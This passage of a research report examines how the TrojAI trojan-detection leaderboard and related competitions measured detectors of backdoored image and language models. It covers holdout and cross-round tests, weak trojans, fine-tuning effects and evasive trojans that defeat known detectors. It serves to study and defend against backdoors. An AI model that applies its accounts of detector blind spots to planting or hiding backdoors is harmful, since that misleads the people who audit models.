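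The two failures don't prove overfitting either. NIST had picked these containers because they scored below a fixed threshold on the test set, and some had probably been lucky. Any group chosen this way will tend to do worse on new models, even if nobody tuned anything to the old ones. Separating luck from tuning would require at least both the test and holdout scores for each container, and NIST's announcement gives only the holdout scores.

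According to NIST, the bug that mislabelled two clean test models did not affect the holdout set. If the leaderboard scores included those two models, a good detector should have had a slightly lower loss on the holdout set than on the test set. That would make luck a slightly less likely explanation for the two failures.

### The later study of Round 4

The test team later checked Round 4, the image classification round of February 2021, more thoroughly by comparing each detector's losses on the training, test and holdout models. A detector that had overfitted to the public training models should do much better on them than on either hidden set. If a team had used repeated submissions to extract information about the test set, its detector should do much better on the test set than on the holdout set.

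The test team found signs of the first problem but not the second. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers's results show this most clearly. After a poor first attempt, the team submitted three detectors that did very well on the training models but poorly on both hidden sets. Its next detector did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and beat the round. Another team, TrinitySRITrojAI, also did worse on the training models and better on both hidden sets with its last detector.

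In the cases the test team presents, scores on the test set were not clearly better than on the holdout set. This comparison is better evidence than the Round 1 check because it covers whole series of submissions, including unsuccessful ones. But it covers only one round, and the published graphs show three teams, one of which never came close to beating the round. Noise in the scores could easily mask a small amount of fitting to the test set.

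When the program combined several detectors into one, scores improved on the test data but not always on the holdout data.

### Detectors moved to other rounds

A detector can do equally well on the test and holdout sets and still fail on a slightly different kind of model. In most rounds, NIST produced the training, test and holdout sets with the same process, using the same network designs, training methods and families of triggers. If a detector relies on some peculiarity of that process, the holdout models will have it too. The holdout set can therefore reveal overfitting, but not over-specialization, where a detector works only on one round's kind of models.

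The test team checked for over-specialization by running detectors from Rounds 2, 3 and 4, which all covered image classification, on models from the other two rounds. The table gives the leading teams' cross-entropy loss.

| Submitted to | Team | Own round | Other two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2 | Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | good | slight success on Round 3, poor on Round 4 |
| Round 2 | TrinitySRITrojAI | good | slight success on both |
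| Round 3 | ARM-UCSD | good | poor on both |
| Round 3 | TrinitySRITrojAI | a little worse than ARM-UCSD | a little better than ARM-UCSD |
| Round 3 | Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | good | several good on Round 2, none good on Round 4 |
| Round 4 | TrinitySRITrojAI | good | poor on both |
| Round 4 | Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | good | some good on Round 2 and fair on Round 3 |

The program's staff count Perspecta-PurdueRutgers's progress as a success because its detectors worked on more rounds over time. However, by Round 4 the team already had training models from Rounds 2 and 3, so a good score on those rounds shows that one detector can cover several familiar kinds of models. A buyer facing a new kind of trojan would care more about how older detectors did on later rounds, where results were mostly poor. Detectors had trouble even between Rounds 2 and 3, although NIST's main change was adversarial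 training.

Some of these failures may be less serious than they look, because a detector could rank another round's models fairly well and still get a bad loss if its probabilities were poorly calibrated. ROC-AUC would have helped to distinguish poor ranking from poor calibration, but the published comparison uses only the loss.

Round 13 of the leaderboard tested whether detectors could cope with triggers that differed from those in the training models. Huster and colleagues report that only one technique achieved a ROC-AUC above 0.8. It used a form of trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that sets off the planted behaviour. Their own weight-based method did little better than guessing.

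But a change of trigger doesn't always defeat weight analysis. In a separate experiment, Huster and colleagues trained models on pictures of clothing, using a checkerboard trigger for some and a watermark for others. They built a detector from clean models and models with one trigger, then tested it on clean models and models with the other trigger. A version that sorted the weights by size before comparing models scored between 0.83 and 1.00 on ROC-AUC. Without sorting, the scores were between 0.45 and 0.63. The test was much easier than Round 13 because the models were small and the two triggers were simple.

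### Models fine-tuned from one source

How NIST trained the models also affected which detectors did well. A model trained from scratch starts with random weights, so two clean models can end up with very different weights even if they do the same job. Fine-tuning adjusts an existing model. If every model in a round is fine-tuned from the same one, a detector can subtract the original weights from each model's weights and look for unusual changes.

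The test team trained models from scratch whenever it could, partly because it found that fine-tuning from a single source made detection significantly easier, especially for weight analysis. But training large models from scratch costs too much, so the object detection rounds and every large language model round started from existing public models.

Huster and colleagues' detector scored at least 0.96 on ROC-AUC for all three network designs in Round 11, whose image models NIST had fine-tuned. On models from another competition, which started from random weights, it scored 0.54, 0.71, 1.00 and 0.44 on four tasks. With the weights sorted, it scored 0.87, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.90. The models also differed in other ways, including how their trojans were made, but the large gain from sorting suggests that the random starting weights caused much of the trouble with the low-scoring tasks.

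Fine-tuned test models can be realistic, because an attacker might fine-tune a popular model and upload the altered copy. The buyer may then be able to download the original for comparison. But the scores would be too optimistic for a buyer who doesn't know where a model came from, or whose supplier trained it from scratch.

### Trojans that work only some of the time

NIST only admitted trojaned models to a round if the trigger worked reliably, but an attacker may not need a reliable trigger. A trojan that works one time in five could be enough if many people use the model or the attacker can show it the trigger repeatedly. Such a trojan could also require fewer poisoned training examples and leave fainter traces in the model.

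The test team had trained some models with weak trojans and left them out of the official sets, so it used them to test existing detectors. In nlp-question-answering-aug2023, a trojaned model normally had to score above 0.75 on a measure of how closely its answers to triggered questions matched the attacker's intended answers. The weaker models mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The team ran every submission made through March 2024 and compared how well each separated clean models from strongly trojaned ones and from weakly trojaned ones. The median fall in ROC-AUC from strong to weak trojans was less than 0.05.

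The results for llm-pretrain-apr2024 were much worse. The test team ran each team's best submission on 12 models whose triggers all worked less than 95% of the time. The four detectors with perfect ROC-AUC scores on the official test set varied widely on these weaker trojans, and the worst did about as well as guessing.

The language-model detectors' larger drop is surprising, since a trojan with a success rate just under 95% counted as weak in that experiment. With so few models, misjudging a handful would cause a large drop. Some decline was also likely because the test team had selected detectors for their high scores on the official set of 12. Still, a perfect score on that leaderboard clearly did not guarantee that a detector would find slightly less reliable trojans.

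Other researchers can now look into this themselves, because NIST has published a collection of leftover models, including some that fell short on accuracy or attack success. NIST warns that some may be badly trained, so researchers would have to check each model's records before using it.

### Reuse of the models and measures

The program's staff describe its datasets as a standard in AI safety research, although outside participation was disappointing. Researchers have reused TrojAI's models in published papers, but usually without the leaderboard's tests on hidden models.

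*Cassandra*, from 2020, reported results on both public and hidden TrojAI models. It tested its detector on the public models by five-fold cross-validation, which means training on four fifths of the models, testing on the rest and repeating until every model has been tested. It reported 92.5% accuracy on the trial round's 200 models and 92.0% on the first round's 1,000. A supplement gave the detector's leaderboard scores from the trial round, which came from models the researchers could not access. The paper also used TrojAI's published software to build 900 models that read handwritten digits.

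The name suggests that the same group submitted the Cassandra-XF container that missed the threshold on the first round's holdout set. If so, the group had 92.0% accuracy on public models and a loss of 0.414 on the holdout set. The two figures are compatible, but the public result alone would have given a better impression.

Huster and colleagues reported both of the program's measures. This doesn't show that researchers outside the program adopted them, because IARPA funded the work and most of the team worked at Peraton, one of the program's contractors.

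Round 9 had nine combinations of language task and network design, with only about 23 training models for each. To test whether the small training set was limiting their method's performance, Huster and colleagues added the test models that NIST had published after the round to the training data, then evaluated the result on the holdout models. All nine classifiers reached a ROC-AUC of at least 0.6, but the average was only 0.77, so more training data didn't solve the whole problem.

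NIST has also published hidden models from other rounds, including the 144 holdout models from Round 2. The page for a much later round, *cyber-git-dec2024*, links to its training, test and holdout models. Anyone can therefore check an old result or try a new detector on the same models, but they can also adjust a detector and retest it as often as they like.

Researchers also divide the models in their own ways. *DeBUGCN* (2025), which presents a detector that uses a neural network for graph data, pooled 752 models from the first round's training and test sets and made a new split. Its results therefore can't be compared directly with those on the old leaderboard, which tested every detector on the same 100 models.

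*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari et al., 2025) used TrojAI models to test a detector that needs no training on labelled examples of trojaned models. The detector takes pictures unlike those the model was trained on and alters them slightly to make the model more confident in its answer. A large rise in confidence is a sign of a trojan, and the cut-off is set using a separate clean model. The paper reports accuracies of 90.7% with a few clean training images and 79.4% with none. This approach leaves less room for overfitting to a round's training set, though researchers could still choose settings that happen to suit the public models.

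### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

Unlike TrojAI, the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the 2022 NeurIPS machine learning conference, let teams download the test networks and upload their predictions. The organisers kept the labels secret. In *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) mention TrojAI as an earlier competition that explored many domains and tasks. They wanted to find out whether trojans designed to evade detection are harder to find. Huster and colleagues note that the challenge was similar to a TrojAI round but was developed independently.

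| | TrojAI | 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| What teams submit | a container | a list of predictions |
| Who holds the test models during the contest | NIST | the teams |
| Scores used for feedback | test set | separate validation set |
| Submission limit | about one every 12 hours | 5 a day on the validation set, 5 in total on the test set |
| Main measure for detection | first cross-entropy loss, later ROC-AUC | ROC-AUC |

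According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's rules page, *Tracks*, the detection track had 1,000 networks each for training, validation and testing. Teams could use the validation scores to improve their detectors, but those scores did not decide the ranking. The test phase opened on 17 October 2022, according to CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge*, and teams had five attempts. These limits greatly reduced how much teams could learn about the test set from their scores. TrojAI instead used the same test set for both feedback and ranking.

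Giving teams the networks had its own drawbacks. Teams could inspect the networks by hand, or compare all 1,000 with each other and look for two groups. A TrojAI container can't make that comparison because it gets one model at a time. The organisers banned teams from training extra trojaned networks, so that those with more computing power wouldn't have an unfair advantage. To enforce the ban, they relied on an honour system, backed by a manual check of the winners' code.

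The challenge received 1,210 submissions from 70 teams. The best detector in the main track scored 0.9998 on ROC-AUC, while the best of three established methods scored only 0.737. In another track, teams created trojans meant to evade detection, and the organisers used one of the most successful methods to train 1,000 networks for a final round. The three established methods scored only 0.49 to 0.60 on these networks, but two teams scored a perfect 1.00.

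Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a trojan can evade known detectors and still be easy for a new one to find. The final round was also a modest test of whether detectors had overfitted, since its trojans came from a method that wasn't in their training set. But all its networks were small ones that read handwritten digits, so the perfect scores are weak evidence about larger models.

The challenge's test networks are public, as the Zenodo data record *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) shows, but in 2024 Huster and colleagues could find labels only for the training networks, so they had to hold back some of those for testing. For TrojAI's Round 9, they could use the original holdout set.

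### Similar methods in newer work

Several newer studies resemble TrojAI but have no documented connection to it. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025) describes the Rayan AI Contest, which tested detectors on a private set of image models and allowed one minute per model. The winning team was right on 79% of the models and the runner-up on 78%. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) used ROC-AUC, averaged over ten random splits, but its authors made their own models with a different toolkit, BackdoorBench. ROC-AUC is a standard measure in machine learning, so using it isn't evidence of TrojAI's influence.

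*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites TrojAI's finding that weight analysis gets worse on large models. It tests a method for reading part of a trigger phrase from a language model's weights. Khilar wrote down the method and fixed every setting before creating the triggers used to test it. The method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary trojaned models. Fixing the method in advance guards against overfitting without a test server, although the same person designed both the method and the test.

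Khilar then trained models to defeat the method by penalising the traces it looks for. The method failed on all of these models, even though their trojans still worked. A hidden test set would have exposed this weakness only if someone had built its models to evade that detector.

The clearest case of researchers borrowing from TrojAI's design involves its clean models. Some of these were trained on data that included the trigger with correct labels, so they learned no bad behaviour from it. A detector that flags such a model has picked up an unusual pattern rather than a trojan. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) credits TrojAI with this idea and applies it to methods that compare a fine-tuned language model with the original.

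Each trojaned model had a control trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For some of the trojaned models, one method ranked the trigger first or second among all the words and word fragments in the model's vocabulary, but it ranked the trigger just as high for the control, which had no trojan.
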